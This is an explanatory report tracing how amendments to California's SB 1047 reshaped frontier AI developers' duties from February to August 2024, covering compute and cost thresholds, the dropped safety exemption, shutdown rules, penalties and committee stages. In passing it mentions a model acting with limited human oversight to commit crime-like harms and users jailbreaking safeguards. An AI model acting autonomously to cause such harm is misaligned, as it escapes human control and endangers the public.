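# How amendments changed developers' duties in California's SB 1047, February to August 2024

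## What SB 1047 was and how it was amended

Senate Bill 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on the companies that train the largest AI models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, introduced it on 7 February 2024. Legislators amended it ten times before both houses passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. The duties in the final text differed a good deal from those in the first.

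Wiener had already outlined the idea in September 2023 in another bill, SB 294. *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, published by his office, describes that bill as a framework under which AI labs would test their most advanced models, tell the state how they planned to respond if the tests revealed a danger, and face strong liability for damage from foreseeable risks. SB 1047 added statutory detail to this outline.

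In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsors are outside groups that promote it and often help write it. A later release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener lists three sponsors. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that published a one-sentence statement on the risk of human extinction from AI in 2023. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic policy, and Encode Justice is a youth-led group concerned with AI. The sponsors did not all stress the same thing. Economic Security California Action's launch release, *Landmark CA legislation would create ‘public cloud’ allowing equitable AI access* (2024), led with CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster for researchers and startups. CalCompute stayed in the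 bill in some form to the end but put no duty on developers.

### What the bill asked of developers

The bill aimed at rare and very large harms. In the final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a "critical harm" could be any of these:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
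- losses on the same scale from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of comparable severity.

Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not count.

Before training began, the developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, build in the ability to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol, a plan for testing the model and managing its risks. The developer also had to publish a redacted copy of the protocol. Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or enable a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Once the model was in use, the developer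 had to send the state Attorney General a yearly statement of compliance and report any safety incident, such as theft of the model, within 72 hours of learning about it. From 2026, the developer also had to hire an outside auditor every year.

These duties applied to "covered models", defined mainly by how much computation went into training them. Engineers measure this computation in floating-point operations, which are simple arithmetic steps. The final text covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros) at a cost above $100 million in cloud computing prices. The bill defined a "computing cluster" as having a capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running at its theoretical maximum, would reach the 10^26 threshold in 10^6 seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run below their maximum and take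 longer.

No model was known to have crossed that threshold when Wiener wrote the bill. He put the largest training runs to date at about 10^25 operations, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the staff analysis for the bill's first hearing. He argued that average performance rises predictably with training compute, though performance on any single task is less predictable. He said existing models already showed warning signs, so developers of much larger ones should test them for dangerous abilities before release. President Biden's executive order on AI used the same threshold as the bill for its reporting requirements.

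A coalition of industry associations led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the committee that a size threshold would catch harmless models and miss harmful ones, because a small model can be more dangerous than a large one. The coalition also said the threshold would be obsolete within a year. The first objection has some force, since compute is only a proxy for danger. In June the staff of a second committee, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, conceded part of it in *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), writing that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of a critical harm and that models trained with 10^26 might turn out to be harmless. But the threshold did give companies a number they could estimate before training, when nobody can yet test what the model will do.

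Training a model produces its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can copy, run or change the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download and cannot then recall the copies, so the final text limited the shutdown duty to models and copies that the developer still controlled.

Fine-tuning adjusts a finished model's weights by training it further on new data. It takes far less computation than the original training. The Assembly committee's staff cited OpenAI's advice that a model's behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 examples. One company can therefore spend $100 million building a model, and another can cheaply alter it in helpful or harmful ways. A law about AI developers has to specify which company is responsible for the altered model.

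### How a California bill changes

A bill goes through one house of the Legislature and then the other, and its text can change at nearly every stage. After introduction, the house's Rules Committee sends it to one or more policy committees, which judge its substance. SB 1047 had two in each house: Judiciary and Governmental Organization in the Senate, then Privacy and Consumer Protection and Judiciary in the Assembly. Because it set up a new state body, it also had to clear each house's Appropriations Committee, which reviews bills that require a state agency to spend money. These committees can hold a bill on a "suspense file" until a later hearing, as the Senate's did with SB 1047 on 6 May and the Assembly's did on 7 August. A bill that passes its committees then goes to the floor, meaning the full house, for a vote.

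The California Assembly's *Glossary of Legislative Terms* classifies amendments by where they arise. A bill's author can submit *author's amendments* before a hearing; the committee chair passes them on, and the house adopts them without a hearing or recommendation. *Committee amendments* come out of the hearing, where members vote that the bill should pass "as amended". *Floor amendments* come last, when the bill is before the full house.

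A committee can only recommend amendments to a bill, which the floor then adopts, as California Globe's *Frequently Asked Questions About California Bill Amendments* explains. The amended text is therefore printed some days after the committee's vote, which causes confusion over the best-known changes to SB 1047. Commentators often call these the 15 August amendments because the Assembly Appropriations Committee voted that day, but the text containing them is dated 19 August.

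When the second house amends a bill, the first must vote on whether to accept the changes, a step called concurrence. It cannot amend the bill further. So after the Assembly passed SB 1047, the Senate could only accept the Assembly's wording in full or send the bill to a conference committee of both houses. The Senate accepted the wording, and staff then proofread the text, certified the dates of passage and delivered it to the governor as the *enrolled bill*. The text of 22 August was therefore the last version that legislators had a chance to rewrite.

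The stages below follow the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* gives the same twelve dates.

| Text | Date in 2024 | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 February | Introduction in the Senate |
| 2 | 20 March | Author's amendments before the Senate Judiciary hearing |
| 3 | 8 April | Amendments from Senate Judiciary, after a 9–0 vote on 2 April |
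| 4 | 16 April | Author's amendments before the Senate Governmental Organization hearing |
| 5 | 30 April | Author's amendments before the Senate Appropriations hearing |
| 6 | 16 May | Amendments from Senate Appropriations, after a 5–0 vote the same day |
| 7 | 5 June | Author's amendments before the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection hearing |
| 8 | 20 June | Amendments from Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection, after an 8–0 vote on 18 June |
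| 9 | 3 July | Amendments from Assembly Judiciary, after a 9–1 vote on 2 July |
| 10 | 19 August | Amendments from Assembly Appropriations, after an 11–3 vote on 15 August |
| 11 | 22 August | Floor amendments in the Assembly |
| 12 | 3 September | Enrolment, after the Assembly's vote on 28 August and the Senate's concurrence on 29 August |

The Senate first passed the bill on 21 May, between the sixth text and the seventh.

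The stage at which an amendment was made is poor evidence of who wanted it. In the June hearing, which CalMatters transcribed, Wiener thanked the committee's chair and staff for their intensive work on the bill and accepted the amendments they had proposed. The August changes came out of the Appropriations Committee, but Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, attributed them to Wiener, the bill's author, in the title of his *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a bill's author may also offer or support amendments at a hearing.

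### Perjury, penalties, injunctions and negligence

Earlier texts of SB 1047 required developers to make certain filings under penalty of perjury. The official digests, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047*, therefore described the bill as expanding the scope of that crime. Perjury is knowingly making a false statement under oath or in a document signed "under penalty of perjury", so an honest mistake does not qualify. Because the person who signs commits the crime, the threat applies to an individual officer as well as the company.

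The bill's other sanctions were civil, meaning the state sues and nobody goes to prison. A *civil penalty* is money that the wrongdoer pays to the state. Where the final text allowed one against a developer, it capped the penalty for a first violation at 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and for later violations at 30 percent. For a model that had just crossed the $100 million threshold, those caps come to about $10 million and $30 million. *Damages*, by contrast, compensate for a loss, although a court may add punitive damages for especially bad conduct.

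An *injunction* is a court order to do something or stop doing it. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary of the March text, the orders the Attorney General could seek included one to delete a model and its weights. For a company with a product on the market, such an order could easily cost more than the penalty.

*Negligence* is the branch of law that makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness. California's Civil Code holds everyone responsible for injuries that result from a lack of "ordinary care or skill", and that rule applied to AI companies with or without SB 1047. According to a legislative analysis of *AB 316*, a 2025 California bill on whether defendants may blame an AI system's autonomy, a plaintiff must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach was the actual and proximate cause of an injury that resulted in damages.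 "Proximate" means close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible.

The *standard of care* is how careful the law requires someone to be. In ordinary negligence, it is reasonable care, meaning the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. A statute can set a different standard.

A statute can also let the state sue before anyone is hurt if a developer skips its safety tests, which is known as pre-harm enforcement. Under ordinary negligence law, the developer owes nothing unless the failure injures someone. Pre-harm enforcement matters more for SB 1047 than for most safety laws because the bill addressed harms so large, such as mass-casualty attacks, that money from the developer would repair very little of the damage.

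### A yardstick for a duty's force

A duty's practical force depends on whom it binds, what it demands, who can check compliance, and what happens after a breach. SB 1047 never took effect, and no court ever applied its wording to a company, so these factors can measure its force only on paper.

The voluntary commitments that AI companies had already made show why a duty can't be judged only by what it demands. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, committed to the White House that they would test their systems internally and externally before release and guard their unreleased model weights. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff pointed out that SB 1047 would require similar safeguards of the same companies. But the commitments bound only the companies that chose to sign, gave no state official a right to inspect their work, and carried no penalty.

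The final text also placed a smaller, clearly defined duty on anyone operating a computing cluster above the size given earlier. When a customer bought enough computing power to train a covered model, the operator had to record who the customer was and how they paid, and assess whether they meant to train such a model. The operator had to keep records for seven years and show them to the Attorney General on request. A first violation could cost up to $50,000 and later ones up to $100,000 each, with a total limit of $10 million for related violations.

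The final text gave several parties a role in checking developers. The Attorney General could demand the full safety protocol and audit report, and the public could read redacted versions. The auditor saw the developer's unredacted materials. Employees with reasonable cause to believe their company was breaking the rules could tell the Attorney General or the state Labor Commissioner, and the company could not lawfully punish them for it.

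An amendment can weaken a duty without changing the sentence that states it. Raising the cost threshold means the duty applies to fewer companies, and eliminating the office that reads the filings means they may go unread. Amendments can also weaken a duty in one way while strengthening it in another. A legislature might reduce the penalty for a false filing and, in the same text, require an independent audit. Whether the duty is then weaker overall depends on whether a developer had more reason to fear the penalty or the audit.

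## The bill as introduced and the Senate's changes, February to May 2024

In the version of SB 1047 that Wiener introduced on 7 February 2024, a developer's duties depended mostly on whether it could make a "positive safety determination" about a covered model. To make one, the developer had to be able to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one. A developer that could make the determination was exempt from most of the bill's duties, while all of them applied to other developers of covered models. Amendments between March and May made the determination optional and renamed it but kept this basic design.

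Under the February text, a hazardous capability was a model's capacity to enable a critical harm, which the bill already defined much as the final text would. A capability counted only if the harm would be significantly harder to cause without a covered model, which excluded help that people could already get from smaller models or reference works. It counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned or otherwise modified the model. A developer could not clear a model just by showing that it refused dangerous requests, because further training can remove the refusals.

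### The path a developer had to follow

The main duties applied to a company training a covered model from scratch, and mostly left out derivative models. For such a company the steps were these:

1. Before training, the developer had to decide whether it could make a positive safety determination.
2. If it could, it had to send a sworn certification of its reasons to the Frontier Model Division, a new state office. It could then train and release the model without the duties in the later steps.
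3. If it could not, it had to put security measures and a written safety plan in place before training. It could not start training while an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.
4. After training, it had to test the model and decide again. A positive finding at this point ended the stricter duties.
5. If it still could not make the finding, it had to add safeguards before release, hold the model back if an unreasonable risk remained, and certify its compliance every year.

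The bill gave developers an easier way to complete the first step, based on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. A developer could make the determination if its planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a model that already had a positive determination, or than a model outside the bill's scope that manifestly lacked hazardous capabilities. Suppose one company trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, tested it and found nothing hazardous. A second company planning a weaker model with 2 × 10^26 operations could rely on that finding, so the heaviest duties would have fallen on the company with the most capable model.

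The developer of a cleared model still had to report safety incidents within 72 hours, publish a uniform price schedule if it sold access, and let employees report violations to the Attorney General. It also had to re-evaluate its safeguards periodically as models grew more capable.

A developer without a determination had many more duties. It needed cybersecurity appropriate to risks that included "advanced persistent threats", the bill's term for skilled and well-funded attackers. It also had to be able to promptly shut down the model and all copies and derivatives in the custody, control or possession of "a person". The text did not limit "a person" to the developer, so it was unclear what a developer would have to do about weights that other people had downloaded.

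The written safety and security protocol had to name the tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. It also had to describe the conditions that would require a shutdown and be clear enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer was following it. The developer had to put senior staff in charge of carrying out the protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, review it every year and submit any revision within ten business days. The bill also required audits, but involving third parties only "as appropriate", which in practice left the choice to the developer.

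The protocol could provide assurance that the developer's safeguards would prevent critical harm from a hazardous capability, rather than show that the model would be harmless. A company could therefore build and sell a model capable of helping to design a biological weapon if its safeguards kept people from using the model that way. Before release, the safeguards also had to make harmful actions traceable, as far as reasonably possible, to the model and the user responsible.

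The developer also had to follow "covered guidance", both in making the determination and, if it could not make one, in everything it did afterwards. This guidance came from three sources:

- the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, and the Frontier Model Division;
- the best practices of comparable developers, along with practices that experts in academia and the nonprofit sector commonly recognised;
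- the safety standards of standards-setting organisations.

A new academic consensus could become a legal duty for developers without a vote in the Legislature or a regulation from any agency.

### Mistaken determinations

A positive determination removed so many duties that developers had a reason to reach one too easily. To counter this, the February text held a developer to the full list of duties if it relied on an "unreasonable" determination. A determination was unreasonable if it was wrong because the developer had failed to consider weaknesses in its testing or reasonably foreseeable risks.

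A risk was foreseeable if, by the time of release, another developer of a comparable model, the US AI Safety Institute (a federal body within NIST), the Frontier Model Division, or a testing or standards organisation cited by the institute or the division had identified it. This rule was demanding because a developer might make its determination before training, months ahead of release, and a competitor's discovery in the meantime could make that determination unreasonable. The text did not require the competitor to have published its discovery.

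The amendments of 20 March let a developer that made a good-faith error about a determination remain in compliance if it reported the error to the Frontier Model Division within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other duties. This new rule gave companies a reason to report their own mistakes, but it could conflict with the older one, because a company could honestly believe in its determination and still have missed a risk that a competitor had already found. The Senate Judiciary Committee's staff noted both provisions in their analysis for the 2 April hearing but did not say which would prevail.

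The text of 16 April settled the question in the developer's favour. A determination resulting from a good-faith error was not unreasonable if the developer had reported the error under the March rule. The protection still applied only to decisions made before training and kept the 30-day limit, so a developer that discovered its error after several months of public use could not rely on it.

### Could anyone decide before training?

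The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies told the Judiciary Committee that SB 1047 put developers in a "perpetual catch-22". They read the bill as barring developers from training a model before making the determination, but a developer could not make the determination without testing the trained model. They concluded that the bill would prevent companies from training frontier models altogether.

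The committee's staff replied that the coalition had misread the bill, which only required a developer to determine *whether* it could make a positive determination. "No" was an acceptable answer, and the staff expected most developers to give it before training because of how powerful the models were likely to be. Those developers could still train their models once they had put the required protections in place.

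The staff were right about the wording. The clause on pre-training protections applied expressly to models without a determination, which would make no sense if the bill prohibited training them. Three days after the hearing, CalChamber (2024) nevertheless published an account of the vote that described the bill as requiring developers "to make a positive safety determination before initiating training".

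The coalition had still identified a real difficulty, because a developer had to judge whether a model posed an unreasonable risk before the model existed, and could not begin training if it did. The developer also had to specify tests for abilities that nobody had yet observed. Even the benchmark shortcut required predicting that the model would score lower on *every* relevant test, and Wiener himself had told the committee that performance on individual tasks was harder to predict than average performance. Before training, the determination would therefore have been useful mainly to companies building models clearly weaker than existing ones. A company at the frontier would probably have had to take on all the duties, at least until it had tested the finished model.

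### The texts of 20 March and 8 April

The March amendments also changed which models the bill covered. The February text covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations "in 2024", models that developers could expect to perform similarly on common benchmarks, and models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability. The March text kept the operations test and replaced the other two with a single performance test. Under that test, the bill also covered a model if its training used enough computing power that one could reasonably expect it to match a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024.

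The performance test was meant to keep up with gains in efficiency. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so a later model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations might match a 2024 model that had needed 10^26. A threshold based only on operations would miss the later model. *Thoughts on SB 1047*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, explained that a model fell outside the bill only if it was below the operations threshold and was not expected to match that 2024 performance.

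The test's threshold stayed at the 2024 level while the cost of reaching it fell, so the bill would have applied to more developers each year, including smaller companies. The test's wording was also vague. The Chamber's coalition complained that developers could not tell what it meant in practice. The committee's staff agreed that the definition lacked clarity and asked who would decide which benchmarks were "commonly used". Wiener promised to work on the problem, and later told senators that the April amendments authorised the Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on whether a model was covered.

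The words "in 2024" in the operations test were a drafting mistake. Read literally, they limited the test to models trained during that year, before the bill could have taken effect. The committee explained in a footnote to its analysis that the words should already have been removed and that Wiener had agreed to remove them. The 8 April amendments removed them from the operations test but kept them in the performance test, which needed a fixed year for comparison. The only other change on 8 April was a new definition of "artificial intelligence model", which the committee had worked out with Wiener and others as a start towards a common definition for the dozens of AI bills then before the Legislature.

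The March amendments also made smaller changes to developers' duties. If a model had a positive determination, its developer no longer had to report theft of the model's weights or a critical failure of the controls on it. The benchmark shortcut now also required the planned model to have no greater general capability than the model it was compared with, so a company could no longer clear a capable model simply because it did badly on the listed tests.

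All nine votes for the bill in the Judiciary Committee came from Democrats, according to Open States' *Vote on SB 1047* (2024). The two Republicans, Roger Niello and Scott Wilk, did not vote.

### 16 April: a required decision becomes an optional exemption

The amendments of 16 April made the most important change of the spring to the bill's design. Earlier versions provided that a developer "shall" determine whether it could make a positive safety determination, but the amended bill provided that it "may" determine whether its model qualified for a "limited duty exemption". The definition of the exemption repeated that of the positive safety determination almost word for word, so the finding was as hard to make as before. Despite the new name, no official had to grant the exemption. The developer still made the finding alone and certified it to the state.

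Under the February text, a company broke the law if it began training without considering whether its model qualified for an exemption. Under the April text, it could lawfully skip that step, but it then had no exemption and owed the full list of duties. For a company that expected to find that its model did not qualify, the change removed only a formality. The change mattered more to the argument with industry, since nobody could now plausibly read the bill as requiring a company to find that its model qualified before training it.

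After training a model without an exemption, the developer still had to test it and decide whether it qualified for one. The sentence imposing that duty kept the term "positive safety determination", presumably by mistake, since the same amendments had deleted the term from the definitions.

The April text also rewrote the rules on covered guidance. The Chamber's coalition had argued that nobody knew what counted as an "industry best practice" or a "standards setting organization", and wanted California to wait until the US AI Safety Institute had finished its work. Wiener had replied that the definition was deliberately open-ended, because the field was changing and nobody could yet list all the appropriate guidelines or the bodies that would write them. The committee's staff accepted the aim but called the language "arguably overly vague".

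Under the amendments, covered guidance no longer included practices recognised by academic and nonprofit experts or standards from standards-setting organisations. It still included guidance from NIST and the Frontier Model Division and the practices of comparable developers, but only where these were relevant to the risks of models that might have hazardous capabilities.

The amendments also added a broad new duty. Before training, and again before release, a developer without an exemption had to take any other measures "reasonably necessary" to prevent hazardous capabilities or manage their risks, in light of applicable guidance from the Frontier Model Division, NIST and standard-setting organisations. Developers had previously had to implement all of the standards organisations' applicable safety standards. Now they had to weigh those organisations' guidance in deciding what was reasonably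 necessary. Because the new duty had no fixed limit, a developer could complete every listed step and still break the law by omitting a measure that a court later considered necessary. It is unclear whether this exchange made the bill less or more demanding overall.

Other changes added to developers' duties. Their testing procedures now had to address the possibility of someone using a covered model to modify models or create another one with hazardous capabilities. Developers had to give employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting violations, update them monthly on the response to their reports, and share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Whistleblower protection now extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on hazardous capabilities. Another change narrowed incident reporting, so that unsafe autonomous behaviour by a model was reportable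 only if it materially increased the risk that someone would use a hazardous capability.

The same amendments revised the perjury clauses and the Attorney General's powers. They did not include the independent audits proposed by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology and supported the bill. The institute had told the Judiciary Committee that large technology companies "should not be grading their own homework". It wanted the bill to let the Frontier Model Division audit developers, or else require developers to hire certified independent auditors. The committee's staff thought such audits might be critical because oversight would require so much technical skill. The April text still let developers decide whether to have outside audits, and it made the state's planned accreditation scheme for outside certifiers explicitly optional.

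The institute also failed to persuade Wiener to remove the $500 million threshold for damage from cyberattacks and autonomous crimes. It had argued that developers would find that figure extremely hard to assess in early testing. A test can show that a model finds security flaws in software, but it can hardly show how many dollars of damage an attacker would do with them.

### The second hearing and the Senate vote

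The Senate Governmental Organization Committee heard the bill on 23 April. According to the transcript in CalMatters' *Senate Standing Committee on Governmental Organization* (2024), Ben Golombek of the California Chamber of Commerce called its requirements vague, impractical and in some cases technically infeasible. He listed "positive safety determinations" among the uncertain terms. The amendments had renamed the term a week earlier but kept its definition, so the criticism still applied.

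Golombek also objected that a developer would be liable for failing to block every conceivable harmful use, even when a third party had "jailbroken" the model by getting around its safeguards. This overstated the duty, because the bill concerned only critical harms and required "reasonable" safeguards. But Golombek was right that the bill made developers plan for what other people might do to their models, since abilities that emerged only after someone else modified a model could count as hazardous capabilities.

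Wiener told the committee that the bill did not require perfection and that nobody could reduce the risk to zero. He said leading companies already used the kinds of testing the bill required, such as red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Some supporters had wanted the state to license models and approve them before release, but Wiener had left that out of the bill.

The Chamber argued that states should wait for federal standards. Wiener answered that Congress had failed for years to pass laws on data privacy and social media, and that an executive order was not a substitute because a president could revoke it "in a heartbeat". President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI in January 2025.

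Opponents also disagreed with Wiener about which companies the bill would burden. Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, had told the Judiciary Committee that the bill would protect the largest existing developers. It argued that models built on theirs would be exempt from most of the duties, while a newcomer training its own model would have to meet them all. Wiener replied that the duties applied only to a handful of companies training models that cost more than $100 million. At the April hearing he named Imbue, a startup that would be subject to the bill and supported it. The $100 million figure was only an estimate of what such models cost at the time. The text of 16 April contained no cost threshold, so the bill could cover companies with much smaller budgets as computing became cheaper.

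Wilk, the committee's Republican vice-chair, had abstained in the Judiciary Committee because the subject seemed too difficult for many legislators to understand. After reading more about AI, Wilk supported the bill, preferring to "err on the side of safety". The committee approved it 11–0.

Wiener submitted more amendments on 30 April, while the bill was awaiting its hearing in the Appropriations Committee. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024) shows that the bill had four Democratic authors by 10 May, one more than the 16 April text named. The new author was Senator Rubio, whom the 5 June text lists as a coauthor. The Appropriations Committee amended the bill and released it from the suspense file on 16 May. Five Democrats voted in favour, and Open States lists the committee's two Republicans, Brian Jones and Kelly Seyarto, as not voting.

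Neither round of amendments removed the exemption or again required developers to determine whether a model qualified for it. Digital Policy Alert's *Passed Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) describes the bill the Senate approved on 21 May, under which developers could choose to make this determination before training. To qualify a model, they still had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that it had a hazardous capability. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1, according to the Assembly privacy committee's June analysis.

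## The Assembly's first rewrites, June and July 2024

When SB 1047 reached the Assembly in late May 2024, a developer could still exempt its own model from most of the bill, and the performance test could bring more companies under the bill every year. Amendments over the next six weeks removed both the exemption and the test. After Wiener's changes of 5 June, the bill no longer covered developers that trained their models cheaply or efficiently. Two Assembly committees then tightened the duties of the companies still covered, though they also dropped some of the bill's strictest wording.

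### 5 June: a $100 million floor

The 5 June text, linked on FastDemocracy, deleted the performance test and added a minimum training cost. The bill now covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million.

The cost floor turned Wiener's earlier estimate of what such models cost into a legal requirement. The new clause priced computing power at average market rates for cloud computing, regardless of what the developer paid, so a company could not fall below the floor by owning its chips or negotiating a discount. Salaries and data did not count toward the floor. Developers estimated the cost themselves, but their estimates had to be reasonable. From 2026, the floor would rise each year with consumer prices in California.

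At first, the $100 million floor would have exempted few companies, if any. Encode Justice, one of the bill's sponsors, told the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) that a model above 10^26 operations would cost at least $100 million. The floor would have mattered more as computing became cheaper. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price then halved, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before the bill applied. A startup that reached 10^26 operations some years later, when the leading companies had moved on to much larger models, would probably have had no duties under the bill.

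Without the performance test, the bill placed no duties on developers for a later model that matched a 2024 one with less computation, regardless of its training cost. The new definition consisted of two numbers and was far easier to apply. But a model's danger depends on what it can do, and the bill no longer covered a model just because it was as capable as the ones Wiener had been worried about.

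The deletion also broke the benchmark shortcut to the limited duty exemption. The shortcut still required a planned model to score lower on every benchmark relevant under the definition of a covered model, which no longer mentioned any benchmarks. The Frontier Model Division was due to publish guidance on suitable benchmarks by July 2026. The fault never mattered because the exemption itself was removed two weeks later.

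### The shutdown duty and open-source developers

Developers who publish their weights had worried about the earlier duty to be able to shut down copies held by any "person". The 5 June text limited the duty to copies on machines held by the original model's developer or by the operator of a computing cluster. The duty no longer covered weights that a company had downloaded to its own modest servers or that a thief had copied to a private machine.

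The definition still covered a downloaded copy running on a large cluster. The bill excluded many such copies by exempting models accessed under a licence that was neither granted at the licensor's discretion nor separately negotiated between the parties. This describes a standard open-source licence, which anyone can accept by downloading the model. The Chamber called the exclusion "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and said it did not go far enough.

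On 20 June, the privacy committee simplified the definition of a full shutdown to mean stopping the training of a covered model, the model itself, or all derivatives "controlled by a developer". Unmodified copies counted as derivatives, so the duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. The committee's staff explained that developers could build the shutdown capability into the hardware that trained or ran a model, and that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch". The words about the model itself did not mention control, which left a small ambiguity until the enrolled bill added that condition.

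After these changes, a developer still had to put reasonable safeguards in place against harm from derivatives, including those that other people made, which was another open-source concern. If a developer publishes a model's weights, those safeguards have to be in the model before release. The Chamber argued that liability should rest with the user who meant to do harm. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory, Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, wrote that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models" on which startups and small businesses relied. Meta had published the weights of its Llama models. The June texts did limit how much fine-tuning by others the original developer was responsible for. The limit was 25 percent of the original computing power in the 5 June text and 3 × 10^25 operations in the 20 June text.

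### 20 June: the end of the exemption

The 20 June text removed the limited duty exemption, so every developer of a covered model now had the full set of duties. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found it confusing that the bill had developers assess a model before it existed, and they quoted the Chamber's "catch-22" argument at length. They also reasoned that the bill was based on the assumption that models above a certain size were inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them completely.

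The Chamber's complaint thus helped to produce a stricter bill, because the committee responded by removing the exemption developers were trying to qualify for. But the complaint concerned only the decision, made before training, about whether a model qualified. A developer could still test a finished model, so the case for ending the exemption after training rested on the claim that all very large models are risky. Yet the same staff thought that models of this size might turn out to be harmless.

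The amendments also removed the exemption's supporting rules, including the protection for developers that reported good-faith errors and the rule under which a competitor's discovery could make an exemption unreasonable.

The new structure followed the life of a model:

1. Before training, the developer had to secure the model, be able to shut it down, and adopt a safety and security protocol. It also had to put senior staff in charge of the protocol, send a copy to the Frontier Model Division, and take other reasonable measures to prevent unreasonable risks.
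2. Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing a critical harm and put reasonable safeguards in place. As far as reasonably possible, it also had to make the model's actions traceable to the model.
3. The developer could not release the model, or use it commercially or publicly, if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative could cause or enable a critical harm.

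Developers then had to certify their compliance and re-evaluate their safeguards every year. Earlier texts had required re-evaluation only "periodically".

Frontier companies already faced most of these duties, because they probably would not have qualified for an exemption. The change most affected companies building large but unexceptional models, which might earlier have relied on a competitor's clean test results. They would now have to write a protocol, secure their models and file with the state like other developers. Their burden would still have been lighter in practice, since the bill required security measures appropriate to the model's risks and "reasonable" safeguards.

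### What the committee tightened and what it loosened

Earlier versions of the bill required developers to "refrain" from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The staff found in Merriam-Webster that the word can mean resisting a passing impulse, and concluded that the bill arguably required developers only to try not to release a dangerous model. A court would probably have read the old wording as a prohibition anyway. The bigger change was that the new release rule also covered harm that a model caused by itself, while the old one concerned only the chance that "an individual" would use the model to cause harm.

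The same rewrite also removed the ban on training. Since February, a developer without an exemption could not begin training a model while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 20 June, the bill prohibited only release and commercial or public use where such a risk existed. The developer's protocol still had to provide reasonable assurance, which the June texts defined as less than full or practical certainty, that the developer would not produce a model with that risk. The old ban had been hard to apply, but it was the only rule that could have stopped a company from starting to build a dangerous model. Some of the harms in the bill, such as those from stolen weights, can occur without a release.

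The committee softened several other requirements. Instead of implementing all covered guidance, developers had to "consider" guidance from the Frontier Model Division, NIST and other reputable standards bodies. Their tests no longer had to leave a "reasonable margin for safety". They had to report a theft of weights or a failure of controls only if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. They also no longer had to make harmful acts traceable to the user responsible, which would have been nearly impossible for a developer of downloadable weights.

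As drafted, the new structure required a developer to complete its assessment "before using" the model, but the developer could not test the model without using it. The enrolled bill fixed this by exempting use for training, reasonable evaluation or legal compliance.

The committee also closed two loopholes in the bill's definitions. One was in the definition of a developer, which excluded "a computing cluster". The staff asked whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, train its next model there and claim not to be a developer. The new definition made the developer whoever performed the initial training. This closed the loophole but dropped the old reference to owners, so a company that bought a finished model from its developer would have had no developer's duties.

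The other loophole was that most duties had applied only to original models, and an exact copy counted as a derivative. A company could therefore have trained a model, copied it onto different hardware and argued that the copy was exempt. The June text made developers responsible for both models and derivatives. Some duties, such as cybersecurity and incident reporting, covered only derivatives under the developer's control, but the safeguards and the release ban had no such limit.

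### Which harms counted

The committee replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout most of the bill. The staff presented this as a simplification, but it also changed which harms developers had to consider.

The old test compared a harm with what people could do without a covered model, and the staff thought it excluded too many harms. In their example, a robot's stabbing spree could be excluded because the robot's maker could have done the same with a knife. The new text dropped the comparison and excluded only harms from information a model gave out that was "otherwise publicly accessible".

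The new wording was stricter for models that act on their own, but it may have been more lenient for models that give advice. Suppose a model guided a novice through making a biological weapon, using facts scattered across published papers. Under the old test, the model had a hazardous capability if its guidance made the weapon significantly easier to produce, but now its developer could argue that every fact was already public.

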